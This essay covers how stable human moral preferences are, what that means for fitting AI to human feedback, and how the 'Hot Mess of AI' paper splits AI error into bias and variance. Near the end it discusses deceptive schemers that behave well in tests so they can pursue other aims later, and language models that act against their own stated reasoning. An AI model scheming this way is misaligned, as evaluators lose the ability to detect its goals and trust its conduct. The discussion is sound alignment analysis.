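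Some philosophers think the evidence shows that hardly anyone has a character in the usual sense. Gilbert Harman argued for this in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), and John Doris in *Lack of Character* (2002). If people had traits such as honesty and compassion as we normally imagine them, they would behave consistently across very different situations that call for those traits. Psychologists find little of this consistency, and they find that trivial features of a situation can change what people do. On this view, we credit people with broad traits mainly because we overlook how much their situations affect them. Harman suggests that there may be no such thing as character.

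Both rely on experiments such as one that John Darley and Daniel Batson published in 1973. They sent forty seminary students to give a talk in another building, and on the way each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those who had plenty of time, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who were late. Being late for a talk seems a poor reason to ignore someone who may be seriously ill.

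Doris accepts that people have stable "local" traits, which hold in narrow kinds of situation. The children who kept copying from answer keys fit this description well. His argument therefore has little to do with determinism. A child who always copies from answer keys and never takes a coin could be fully deterministic and would fit his account. Someone like Ruth, whose small chance of lying is the same everywhere, would be a counterexample. On this view, it is doubtful whether we should call people honest when their conduct depends on things that have no bearing on honesty, such as the type of test.

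The experiments may be weaker evidence against character traits than they seem. David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) converted the results of several famous experiments, including Darley and Batson's, into correlations of around 0.4. Critics of personality research had dismissed traits because correlations between a trait and a single act rarely exceed 0.3 or 0.4. It is hard to see why a correlation of that size should be decisive for situations if it is too small to matter for traits.

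In *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), Rachana Kamtekar objects that Harman and Doris's argument treats a virtue as an isolated tendency to behave in one stereotyped way. The ancient philosophers thought of it as a way of responding to reasons, which involves a person's whole outlook. A girl who won't take a coin may help a friend cheat because she puts loyalty first, and would then be inconsistent only under the researcher's way of classifying behaviour. This reply works well where people had competing reasons, but less well for the seminarians, unless we think punctuality was a good enough reason to walk past.

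Another reply is that real virtue is rare, as Aristotle thought, so experiments on ordinary people can't refute it. On this view, though, we could no longer call most of our colleagues honest. Christian Miller argues in *Character and Moral Psychology* (2014) that most people have "mixed" traits, which are stable but contain both good and bad tendencies. On his account, we believe cheating is wrong and want to think of ourselves as honest, but we also want to profit by cheating a little when we can still think of ourselves that way.

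Evidence from a simple game fits this quite well. Participants roll a die in private and receive money according to the number they report. Researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can tell that some did if people report too many high numbers. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid £1 per spot, people would average £3.50 by reporting honestly and £6 by always reporting a six, while the people in these studies would average about £4.13.

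Fleeson and his colleagues answered the philosophers in *Virtuous States and Virtuous Traits* (Jayawickreme and others, 2014). They grant that a single act depends heavily on the situation, but argue that people's average behaviour over many situations is stable enough for broad traits to exist. If "honest" describes a distribution of behaviour, as they propose, people can be honest to different degrees even though everyone's behaviour varies. But the correlations behind this reply only show how people compare with one another. A child could consistently rank as the most honest in a class of persistent cheats, and her teacher might still hesitate to call her honest.

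## When the human values to be matched are themselves unstable

To build a machine that shares a person's values, we have to find out what they are, usually by asking questions. If the person answers the same question differently a week later, even a perfectly reliable machine can't agree with both answers. How much this matters depends on how often people's moral judgements change, and why.

### The same dilemmas a week later

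Moral psychologists often use sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which 288 people, nearly all British, rated six such dilemmas from 1 (the agent definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed.

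The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. On average, 49% of people changed their rating of a given dilemma, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale, going from rejecting an act to approving of it or the reverse. Those who crossed it moved by about three and a half points on average, which is too far to count as wavering around the middle. Still, 46% of people never crossed the midpoint on any dilemma.

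The researchers brought 241 participants back for a third session to test whether people had changed their answers because they had reconsidered. A change of mind that comes from reflection should last, but people who had crossed the midpoint on a dilemma once had about five times the odds of crossing it again. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the crossings. Reasoned changes of mind therefore seem to explain only a small part of the crossings, although people don't always know why they changed an answer, and six artificial stories can't represent all of morality.

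### Choosing who gets the kidney

Boerstler and colleagues studied choices closer to those a hospital might hand to a program. In each of ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session. In one of these, patient A was underweight, had one elderly dependant, had waited five years, and would gain 10 years of life and be able to work 20 hours a week. Patient B was obese, had no dependants, had waited three years, and would gain 20 years of life and be able to work 40 hours a week.

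The researchers measured a person's stability on a pair as the share of their answers that matched the one they gave more often, so it can't fall below 50%. In the larger of the two studies, stability was about 99% for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% for three controversial pairs, including the one above. Only 5 of the 52 people analysed never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

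People look steadier in these figures than in the dilemma experiment, partly because the measures differ. If a person gives her usual answer 86% of the time, any two of her answers will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched on 79.6% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to so few answers. When the researchers fitted models to a simulated participant who followed fixed rules without exception, the predictions still matched only 88.6% of the time.

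Their two studies recruited only 30 and 82 people, mostly in the United States, and analysed the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version in *Moral Change or Noise?*, with up to five sessions and eight facts about each patient. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, but only 404 of these completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The results concern the 404, who may have had more patience or interest than those who dropped out.

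When people saw the same pair of patients repeatedly, an average of 6% to 20% of a person's answers differed from their usual one, depending on the pair. The figure was lowest when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. Models of a person's answers in different sessions also agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, with a correlation of −0.12.

The researchers then trained programs to predict people's choices. They compared the 147 participants who were above the median for both stable answers and stable models with the 153 who were below it on both. When a separate program was trained on each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. Some of this gap is unavoidable because no program can reliably predict random answers. But in three of four tests, the unstable group's errors also became more frequent as more questions passed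 since training. This would not have happened if these people had been answering at random with fixed odds. Their odds seem to have changed, and either boredom or reflection could have caused this.

All of these participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients, and the studies lasted days rather than years. Doctors' judgments may be more stable, and anyone's judgments may change more over a decade.

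### Random utility and the Bradley–Terry model

Economists and psychologists have long used random utility models to describe a person who has preferences but doesn't always act on them. Each option has an underlying value to her, and the model adds a random amount, positive or negative, to that value each time she chooses. She picks the option with the highest total. The random amounts often reverse the order of two options if their underlying values are close, but rarely if they are far apart.

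The Bradley–Terry model, which both kidney studies used, is a simple version. If options A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), then

P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))).

This is the softmax formula with two options and a temperature of 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and the logarithm of the odds equals that difference.

A person choosing between two patients might give each one 0.1 points for every year of life gained and 0.15 for every year of waiting. Patient A would gain 20 years and has waited one, for a score of 2.15. Patient B would gain 10 years and has waited two, for a score of 1.30. The difference is 0.85, so she picks A with probability 0.70. If A stood to gain 30 years instead, the difference would be 1.85 and the probability 0.86.

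Researchers don't see the weights, so they estimate them by finding the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable. This method can't separate the strength of her preference from the amount of noise in her choices. If she paid more attention and the noise halved, all her estimated weights would double, and she would pick A with probability 0.85 instead of 0.70, even though she cared about the same things as before.

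Developers of language models use the same idea when they train on human feedback. People choose the better of two answers to a prompt, and the developers fit scores to these choices and adjust the model to write answers with high scores. One of the programs that Keswani and colleagues tested adapts Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method of this kind.

In its basic form, such training assumes that the scores stay the same while people answer. It also assumes that inconsistency comes from noise that matters most when two scores are close, and that preferences never run in a circle, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Developers who pool many people's answers also treat everyone as having the same scores and the same amount of noise.

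If all this is true, inconsistency is useful. When someone picks A 70% of the time, we learn how strongly she prefers it relative to the noise, whereas if she always picks A, we learn only that she prefers it. But developers commonly ask each question only once, so they have to infer the noise from answers to other questions. Boerstler and colleagues also point out that a person's answers are least stable in the close cases, which tell us most about where she draws the line between patients.

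### Slips, near ties and changes of mind

A person who picks A seven times out of ten may have misread the question the other three times, or not paid attention. Boerstler and colleagues found little sign of such simple carelessness. In their larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the controversial pair described above, people also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 seconds when they didn't.

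Keswani and colleagues conclude that instability is not just random noise, because it was greater when people found the choice difficult. But in a random utility model, noise alone would produce the same pattern, because it reverses close choices far more often than easy ones.

The person may not mind which patient gets the kidney. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much priority each participant gave to each patient. On controversial pairs, participants' answers tended to be more stable when the gap in priority between the two patients was larger (a correlation of 0.43), so near-indifference could plausibly explain some of the variation. A seven-to-three split is also consistent with complete indifference, because ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 34% of the time. On this explanation, her values may be perfectly stable even though her answers aren't, but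 Boerstler and colleagues observe that the choice still matters to the patients.

A real change of mind should show up in the order of the answers. Compare these two people:

- AAAAAAABBB
- ABAAABAABA

The Bradley–Terry model gives both people the same scores because each picked patient A seven times. But the first person may have become convinced after the seventh session that patient B has the better claim, while the second seems to go back and forth. A program that learns only from the totals will infer that the first person mildly prefers A, even if she is now convinced that B has the better claim.

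We may not be able to tell whether to respect a change even when we know the order. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, people with stable answers relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They might have been working out what mattered to them, or tired and looking for a shortcut. We can't tell which from their choices alone, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

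### Choosing differently on purpose

People may also vary their answers deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this with 80 students who chose between lotteries for money. One lottery paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens, depending on the roll of a four-sided die, and the alternative paid 16, 16, 94 or 94, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. The students were paid for only one choice, picked at random, so they couldn't gain by building a mixed portfolio.

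When repetitions of a question were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to at least one question. When the researchers asked each question three times in a row, and told the students in advance, 71% still gave different answers at least once. The students varied their answers almost only on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. Forgetfulness or a change of taste can't easily explain this, because the repetitions were seconds apart. In a questionnaire afterwards, most of those who had varied their answers said they had done it on purpose, typically to hedge their bets. In another part of the experiment, 29% paid a token at least once to let a simulated coin decide.

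Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, dispute that deliberate randomising explains ordinary inconsistency. Agranov and Ortoleva had found that people answered hard questions inconsistently even after accounting for how far apart the lotteries were in value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the hard pairs were all very close in value and the easy ones far apart, with nothing in between, so labelling a pair "hard" was already mostly a way of saying its values were close. In new experiments with many intermediate pairs, people were more inconsistent the closer they were to indifference. They were also more willing to let a coin decide, which could make the two behaviours look related even if neither caused the other. The mixtures people chose openly didn't match how often they picked each lottery over repeated questions. When using a coin cost money,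 165 of 221 participants never used one.

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tried to distinguish between the explanations by having 900 people choose between a lottery and a mixture they had made. Someone might first put 70% of the weight on one lottery and 30% on another. If she wanted that mixture, she should take it in full when Adeney later offers it alongside the first lottery. If the 70% only meant that she leaned towards the first lottery, she should put more than half the weight on that lottery. Between 75% and 80% of the mixed choices fitted the second pattern, more than random answers would produce, and fewer than 15% fitted the first pattern.

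The dispute remains unresolved. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the original inconsistency and report that neither task difficulty nor mental load can explain it. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, accept that preferences vary and that people make mistakes, and present the wish to randomise as an additional cause.

Their overview also describes an experiment on a moral choice, in which people could take €7.50 for themselves, take €5 and give another person €5, or toss a coin between the two. About a third chose the coin, compared with 6% when the options were money and a mug for themselves. Neither kidney study offered a lottery, so participants who thought that two patients deserved equal chances could express this only by varying their answers, and nobody knows how many did so.

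### Matching someone who picks A seven times in ten

Elena, a transplant doctor, picks patient A over patient B 70% of the time, and her hospital wants a program aligned with her. The program could copy her odds, picking A with probability 0.7, or it could always pick A. If Elena chooses again, the copying program matches her choice when both pick A or both pick B, which has a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The program that always picks A matches her choice 70% of the time.

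If a program picks A with probability q, its chance of agreeing with Elena is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1. A program that copies her odds, picking A 70% of the time, therefore predicts her next answer less well than one that always picks A. But it matches her overall pattern of decisions better. Over a thousand such cases, it gives about 300 kidneys to patients like B, as Elena would, while the other program gives them none.

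Training on human feedback can produce either program, or something in between. Developers usually reward high scores but penalise the program for moving away from its original behaviour. Suppose it starts by picking each patient half the time, and the standard penalty has weight β. The best policy then has odds of exp(0.85/β) to 1 in favour of A. With β = 1, the program picks A 70% of the time, as Elena does. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 4,900 to 1, so it almost always picks A. Developers may therefore decide which program they get when they choose β, without noticing.

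The case for copying is strongest if Elena varies her choices on purpose. If she thinks that A has a somewhat stronger claim but B still deserves a chance, a program that always picks A misrepresents her view and turns a slight preference into a fixed rule. Even if she picked A only 51% of the time, the program would give every kidney to patients like A. Patients like B would always lose, as Zhang always lost to Adams under the alphabetical rule.

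But if Elena picks B only when she is tired, copying her is perverse. The program never gets tired, yet it would turn down about 300 patients in a thousand to reproduce the effects of her fatigue, and none of those patients would accept that as a reason. Adeney draws a similar conclusion about lotteries. If most mixing comes from noise, people will probably be better off with the option they choose most often than with a mixture of their choices.

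Taking the most frequent answer can also remove a lot of error. If each answer independently has a 70% chance of matching what Elena really thinks, the majority of nine answers will match it about 90% of the time. This works only if her errors are independent and less common than her correct answers. If she habitually overlooks how long patients have waited, asking her nine times will mostly repeat the mistake. And if she has recently changed her mind, most of the answers will reflect her old view.

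### What Elena would decide on reflection

The hospital could instead try to fit the program to Elena's considered judgement rather than to her answers. Her considered judgement is what she would decide if she were rested and informed, had time to think, and knew that she had been answering inconsistently. It resembles the rational and informed preferences on Gabriel's list of possible standards. The table compares the three programs under different assumptions about what that judgement would be.

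| Program | Agrees with a fresh answer | Agrees with her considered judgement if it is A | Agrees with it if it is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies her odds | 58% | 70% | 30% |
| Always picks A | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows her considered judgement | 70% if it is A, 30% if it is B | 100% | 100% |

If the hospital can't find out what Elena would choose on reflection, always picking A has the better chance of matching that choice, as long as A is more likely than B to be it. The fact that she picks A 70% of the time is some evidence that it is. However, people in Boerstler and colleagues' study took longer over their unusual answers, and it's unclear whether they were thinking more carefully or struggling. If slow answers are the careful ones, the minority answer may deserve more weight than its frequency suggests.

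Considered judgement is an attractive standard partly because it explains why we treat the causes of variation differently. We want the program to ignore Elena's slips because she would disown them, and to follow her change of mind because she would stand by it. If she would endorse giving each patient a chance, the program should hold a lottery with the odds she thinks fair, which may differ from those in her record.

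A disadvantage of matching considered judgements is that nobody can observe them directly. A program that gives the kidney to B although Elena usually picks A must be right about what she would conclude on reflection, and a developer could excuse almost any choice by claiming that she would want it on reflection. Reflection can change people's values as well as reveal them. Elena might end up favouring A if a colleague first reminds her of the years of life at stake, but B if the colleague mentions the waiting list first.

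The hospital can reduce these dangers by showing Elena her conflicting answers, letting her explain them, and having the program refer close cases back to her. Keswani and colleagues suggest something similar for people who weigh many facts and answer inconsistently. This would take some of her time, but fewer cases would need it than one might expect from the 70% figure, since people's answers were about 99% stable when one patient clearly had the better claim. If Elena is still torn after this, she has no considered judgement about A and B for the program to follow, and the hospital will need another justification for giving A the kidney every time.

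## Whether a random failure counts as misalignment

Whether an agent's random failures count as misalignment depends on what causes them, and on whether we are judging the agent's aims or its conduct. One argument for not counting them is that they tell us nothing about the agent's values. Elena would disown the choices she made when she was tired, so her hospital has reason to treat them as noise. People likewise forgive a friend who forgot a birthday more easily than one who didn't care about it.

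### Four pharmacists

A customer asks for the cheapest painkiller that works. She leaves with a branded packet for £20, although a £3 packet with the same ingredient was on the shelf. Any of four pharmacists could have sold it to her:

- Greta wants the profit and doesn't care what the customer pays. She has bad values.
- Hugh believes he ought to offer the cheap packet and has resolved to do so, but he earns a bonus on branded medicines and today he gives in. This is weakness of will.
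- Ivy means to hand over the cheap packet and picks up the one next to it. This is a slip.
- Jonas recommends the branded packet in good faith, because he never learned that the two contain the same ingredient. He lacks skill.

The psychologist James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) distinguishes between slips, in which a person's action departs from a good plan, and mistakes, in which the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong.

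| Pharmacist | By a standard of intent | By a standard of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Greta (bad values) | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Hugh (weakness of will) | Misaligned on this occasion | Misaligned |
| Ivy (slip) | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Jonas (lack of skill) | Aligned | Misaligned |

All four sales were equally bad by a standard of conduct, since each cost the customer £17. One bad sale doesn't make a pharmacist misaligned overall, but it counts against her whatever caused it. Ivy passes by a standard of intent, and so does Jonas if his ignorance is innocent. If he stopped reading about medicines ten years ago because he didn't care whether his customers overpaid, his lack of skill comes partly from bad values.

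None of these causes is inherently random or regular. Ivy may pick up the wrong packet unpredictably, or every time because the two packets look alike. Hugh may give in now and then, or every Friday. Jonas will fail every customer who asks him about this painkiller. Greta may cheat everyone or only a few.

### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Hugh is the hardest of the four to classify. Socrates denied that people like him exist, because he thought nobody knowingly does what is worse. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle answers that someone can have knowledge without using it, as a sleeping or drunk person does. A drunk man can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles without understanding them. Hugh could similarly say the words "I ought to offer the cheap one" while thinking about his bonus.

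Aristotle separates weak-willed people from those who do wrong by choice and have no regrets. He compares the weak-willed person to a city that has good laws but doesn't apply them, and the wicked person to a city that applies bad laws. He also likens vice to a chronic disease such as dropsy, and weakness of will, which comes and goes, to epilepsy. So he considers an intermittent failing less bad than a constant one, but he still blames people for it.

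The American philosopher Donald Davidson's *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) defines a weak-willed action as one that a person does intentionally while believing she could do something else and judging that the alternative would be better, all things considered. The action needn't be a pleasant one. Davidson imagines lying comfortably in bed, remembering that he hasn't brushed his teeth, and concluding that he would do better to stay where he is, but getting up to brush them anyway.

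Davidson's puzzle is that people seem to do what they most want to do, and to want most what they judge to be better. If both were always true, nobody could act against her better judgement. He answers that "all things considered" marks a conditional judgement, such as "given all these reasons, staying in bed is better". The judgement that goes with the action is unconditional, and the conditional one doesn't logically entail it. Hugh therefore doesn't contradict himself, but he does break the rule that one should do what one judges best in the light of all one's reasons.

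Hugh's case shows that "intent" is ambiguous. His considered judgement favours the customer, but at the counter he isn't trying to give her what she wants, so he isn't intent-aligned with her on this occasion. He is still more likely than Greta to improve, because a reminder of his own resolution might be enough to change what he does.

Language models can also act against their stated reasons. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) studied agents that stated a rule for a card game before choosing a move. In one case, the agent estimated its position at 0.42, and the rule was to raise above about 0.22. The agent restated the rule correctly but didn't raise, because it judged its hand to have "marginal strength". An agent that couldn't compare two numbers would err about equally in both directions, but these errors were almost all in one direction. An added instruction cut the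 share of decisions with a misapplied rule from 13.9% to 6.8%. The case resembles Hugh's only in the mismatch between stated reasons and action, which doesn't require that the model felt tempted.

Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, try to measure this kind of gap in general. They distinguish a model that has learned the wrong values from one that fails to give the best answers by the values it has learned. They measure the second failure as the expected utility of an ideal reasoner's answers minus that of the model's answers, which is closely related to regret. They found a gap in all eight models they tested, and alignment training reduced but did not eliminate it.

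The measure doesn't distinguish Hugh from Jonas, though. In conversational tasks, Qian and He used a much stronger model as a stand-in for the ideal reasoner. On one set of prompts, a small Llama model scored 0.492 and the stand-in scored 0.713, and some of that gap must come from a difference in ability. In mathematics, they counted every wrong answer as a loss, including answers to problems the model lacked the ability to solve.

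### Two agents that are wrong a tenth of the time

Statisticians divide an agent's error into two parts, regardless of its causes. Bias is the part that recurs across repeated attempts at the same task, and variance is the part that changes between attempts.

Suppose two agents answer yes/no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The stubborn agent always fails the same tenth of the questions and never fails the others. The erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing on every question. Score a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, and let p be the probability that an agent gets a particular question wrong. Its average score on that question is then p away from perfect, and its scores scatter around that average, which gives

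bias² = p², variance = p(1 − p), and total error = p² + p(1 − p) = p.

The erratic agent has a p of 0.1 on every question, while the stubborn agent has a p of 1 on a tenth of the questions and 0 on the rest.

| | Stubborn agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² (average over questions) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Variance (average over questions) | 0 | 0.09 |
| Total error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of error due to variance | 0 | 0.9 |
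| Wrong after a majority vote of three answers | 10% | 2.8% |
| Wrong after a majority vote of nine answers | 10% | 0.09% |

The stubborn agent gives the same answer all nine times, so a majority vote changes nothing. The erratic agent's errors rarely coincide, so a vote removes nearly all of them. As with Elena's nine answers, this works only if the errors are independent and in the minority. If an agent gets a question wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of nine answers is wrong 73% of the time, even though 40% of the agent's error on that question is variance.

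People fall somewhere between the two. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), participants answered the same everyday reasoning problems twice and made broadly consistent errors both times, which inattention and guessing can't fully explain.

### *The Hot Mess of AI*

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this division to language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to know how very capable systems will fail. A system might steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended, which they identify with bias, or it might be a "hot mess" and do things that serve no goal at all, which they identify with variance.

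Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that is due to variance:

error-incoherence = (sum of variances over all questions) / (sum of errors over all questions).

Error-incoherence, the fraction of total error that comes from variance, is 0 for the stubborn agent and 0.9 for the erratic one. It doesn't depend on how much error there is. If a model's bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.04, its total error drops from 0.20 to 0.05 while its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

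In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They used two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (hard science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge), and SWE-bench, where models try to fix real software faults and automatic tests check the repairs. They also asked the models about their own attitudes to matters such as being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples for each question. For GPQA and MMLU, these came from ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three answers for each set, so "variance" there includes the effect of changing the examples as well as random sampling.

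The researchers used squared errors for software repair, as in the example of the two agents. The main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic measure of the distance between probability distributions, and squared errors gave similar results.

The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. In software repair, it also rose with the number of actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone might have produced this pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more and those with less reasoning than the median. The answers with more reasoning were more incoherent, although they were about as accurate.

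Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference between a model's naturally long and naturally short answers.

The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind. On easy questions, their remaining errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the paper calls this trend noisy. The older Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, except for Llama 3 on MMLU.

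The researchers also averaged o4-mini's answers to the science questions. Averaging E answers divided the variance by E, as theory predicts, and did not change the bias. If we averaged nine answers from the erratic agent, its variance would fall from 0.09 to 0.01 while its bias² stayed at 0.01, and its error-incoherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again.

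### Small models walking downhill

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models whose goal they knew exactly, which was to reach the lowest point in the four-dimensional equivalent of a long, narrow valley. They recorded 20,000 walks by an ordinary program that moves towards that point in small steps of fixed length, always taking the steepest way down. They then trained very small language models, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict each step from the current position. Each model then had to walk on its own for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

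Error-incoherence rose as the walks went on. Larger models ended nearer the lowest point, but size reduced their bias much faster than their variance. The paper concludes that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

These models used greedy decoding, so each would always take the same path from a given starting point. The variance comes from comparing different starting points. A deterministic agent's errors can therefore be mostly variance if the evaluator treats different situations as repetitions of one task.

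The paper also reports a small survey that one of its authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, first published in 2023. Four people listed a total of 60 AI models, living things, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked them all by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, described as how well one fixed set of goals explains their behaviour. In every category, the more intelligent entries tended to rank as less coherent. With only eleven people doing the ranking, the results mostly reflect their impressions. The coherence ranking also measures something other than variance, because a large company that pursues many aims at once would rank low even if it pursued each of them without any variation.

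Hägele and colleagues infer from this that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down. They still worry that developers will specify goals badly during training, since a capable system might pursue them consistently, and they think research on this problem becomes relatively more important.

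### The dispute over "coherence"

The first version of the paper called its measure "incoherence". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique on an online forum, objected that this conflates a technical meaning with the ordinary one. In the technical sense, a rock that always does the same thing would count as highly coherent. RobertM also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, but he sees no reason to conclude that it won't coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests.

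The arithmetic of yes/no questions supports part of this complaint. An agent that fails one question in a thousand at random has a variance of 0.000999 and a bias² of 0.000001, almost exactly RobertM's figures. If an agent fails a single question of this sort with probability p, the share of its error due to variance is p(1 − p)/p, or 1 − p, which is its accuracy. So as an agent becomes more accurate on such a question, a larger share of its error counts as "incoherent". This can't explain why error-incoherence rose on longer and harder questions, where accuracy was lower, but it is a reason for care in comparing large models with small ones.

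RobertM also objected that, on his reading, most of the experiments showed coherence staying the same or increasing with model size. In four of the five groups of questions, for example, larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent. He also denied that the results bear on superintelligent systems. The small models in the valley experiment had high bias because they couldn't do the task, whereas the worry about misalignment concerns systems that could do what we want but are disposed to do something else. In the pharmacist example, this would be like measuring how fast Jonas learns and using the result to draw a conclusion about Greta.

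He added that the paper assumes there are no deceptive schemers, meaning systems that behave well during tests so they can pursue other aims later. A co-author replied that a schemer fits the framework easily, as an agent with a large bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome we don't want. That is right if the measurement covers every situation the system will meet. But a schemer gives correct answers during tests, so an evaluator who can only test it would find neither bias nor variance. The same problem arises with a shop assistant who steals only when the camera is off.

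Another co-author accepted much of the criticism, conceding that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. "Cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise, which leaves out other things people mean by coherence, such as making few errors or making errors that are consistent with each other within a single conversation. The co-author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

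The revised paper therefore uses the term "error-incoherence". In the accompanying blog post, the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" was changed to say that scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent, and the results are now described as "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence". Hägele and colleagues also added a paragraph explaining that their method needs a well-defined correct answer, so it can't show much about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. They kept the claim that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, and still consider the result about length their most robust.

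A commenter on RobertM's critique pointed out that the best strategy in many games is random, a problem the revision doesn't address. Someone who plays rock, paper, scissors perfectly chooses each with probability one third, and a measure that allows only one correct move would count most of these choices as errors. It would also count it as error when a novelist's assistant suggests a different plot each time. Hägele and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing tasks with one correct result, but many of the tasks people give to agents don't have one.

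### Does longer reasoning make errors less consistent?

Another critic accepts the correlation between length and error-incoherence but denies that the main experiment shows anything about the models. Perhaps a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of a question's four options, while a long argument can support any of them. Answers with long reasoning would then vary more for any reasoner, because of how the question is built. Comparing long and short answers to the same question doesn't rule out this explanation or the reverse order of causes, in which a model's uncertainty between options makes it both reason for longer and answer less consistently.

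A better test would change the reasoning and hold everything else fixed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, came close by switching the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. Each model answered every problem eight times, and Althoubi measured the probability that two randomly picked wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives six wrong answers, four of them "12" and two "15", this probability is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or about 0.47.

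With reasoning on, wrong answers coincided more often in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five tests. On the science questions, the smaller model's figure rose from 0.650 to 0.771. Because the models got fewer problems wrong when they reasoned, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems they had trouble with in both modes. The result held in all nine cases with enough data.

This result and that of Hägele and colleagues can both be true, although they look like opposites. Althoubi compares reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compare longer with shorter reasoning. The measures also differ, and an agent can fail at random but make the same mistake each time. For example, suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing each question, and its wrong answers to a given question are always the same. Most of its error is still variance, because nobody can predict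 when it will fail.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) looked for contradictions within a single explanation, which is closer to one of the other senses of coherence. Among agents that had failed a task about waiting or eating, those that used reasoning words such as "because", "if" and "but" more frequently were more likely to argue for both options. The rate was 0.43% in the quarter with the fewest such words per hundred and 1.89% in the quarter with the most. However, the correlation was only 0.04, and anyone who mentions both sides is likely to use "but".

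Nobody seems to have directly replicated the study by Hägele and colleagues, so the result about length rests on one team's measurements of models from 2025. The correlation is well supported for those models, but its cause is unsettled.

### What variance can hide

A third critic objects that error-incoherence lumps together at least three kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier. It may cause harm because it never looked for a fact it could have learned by asking one question. Or it may have all the relevant information and still cause harm because its values are wrong for that kind of situation.

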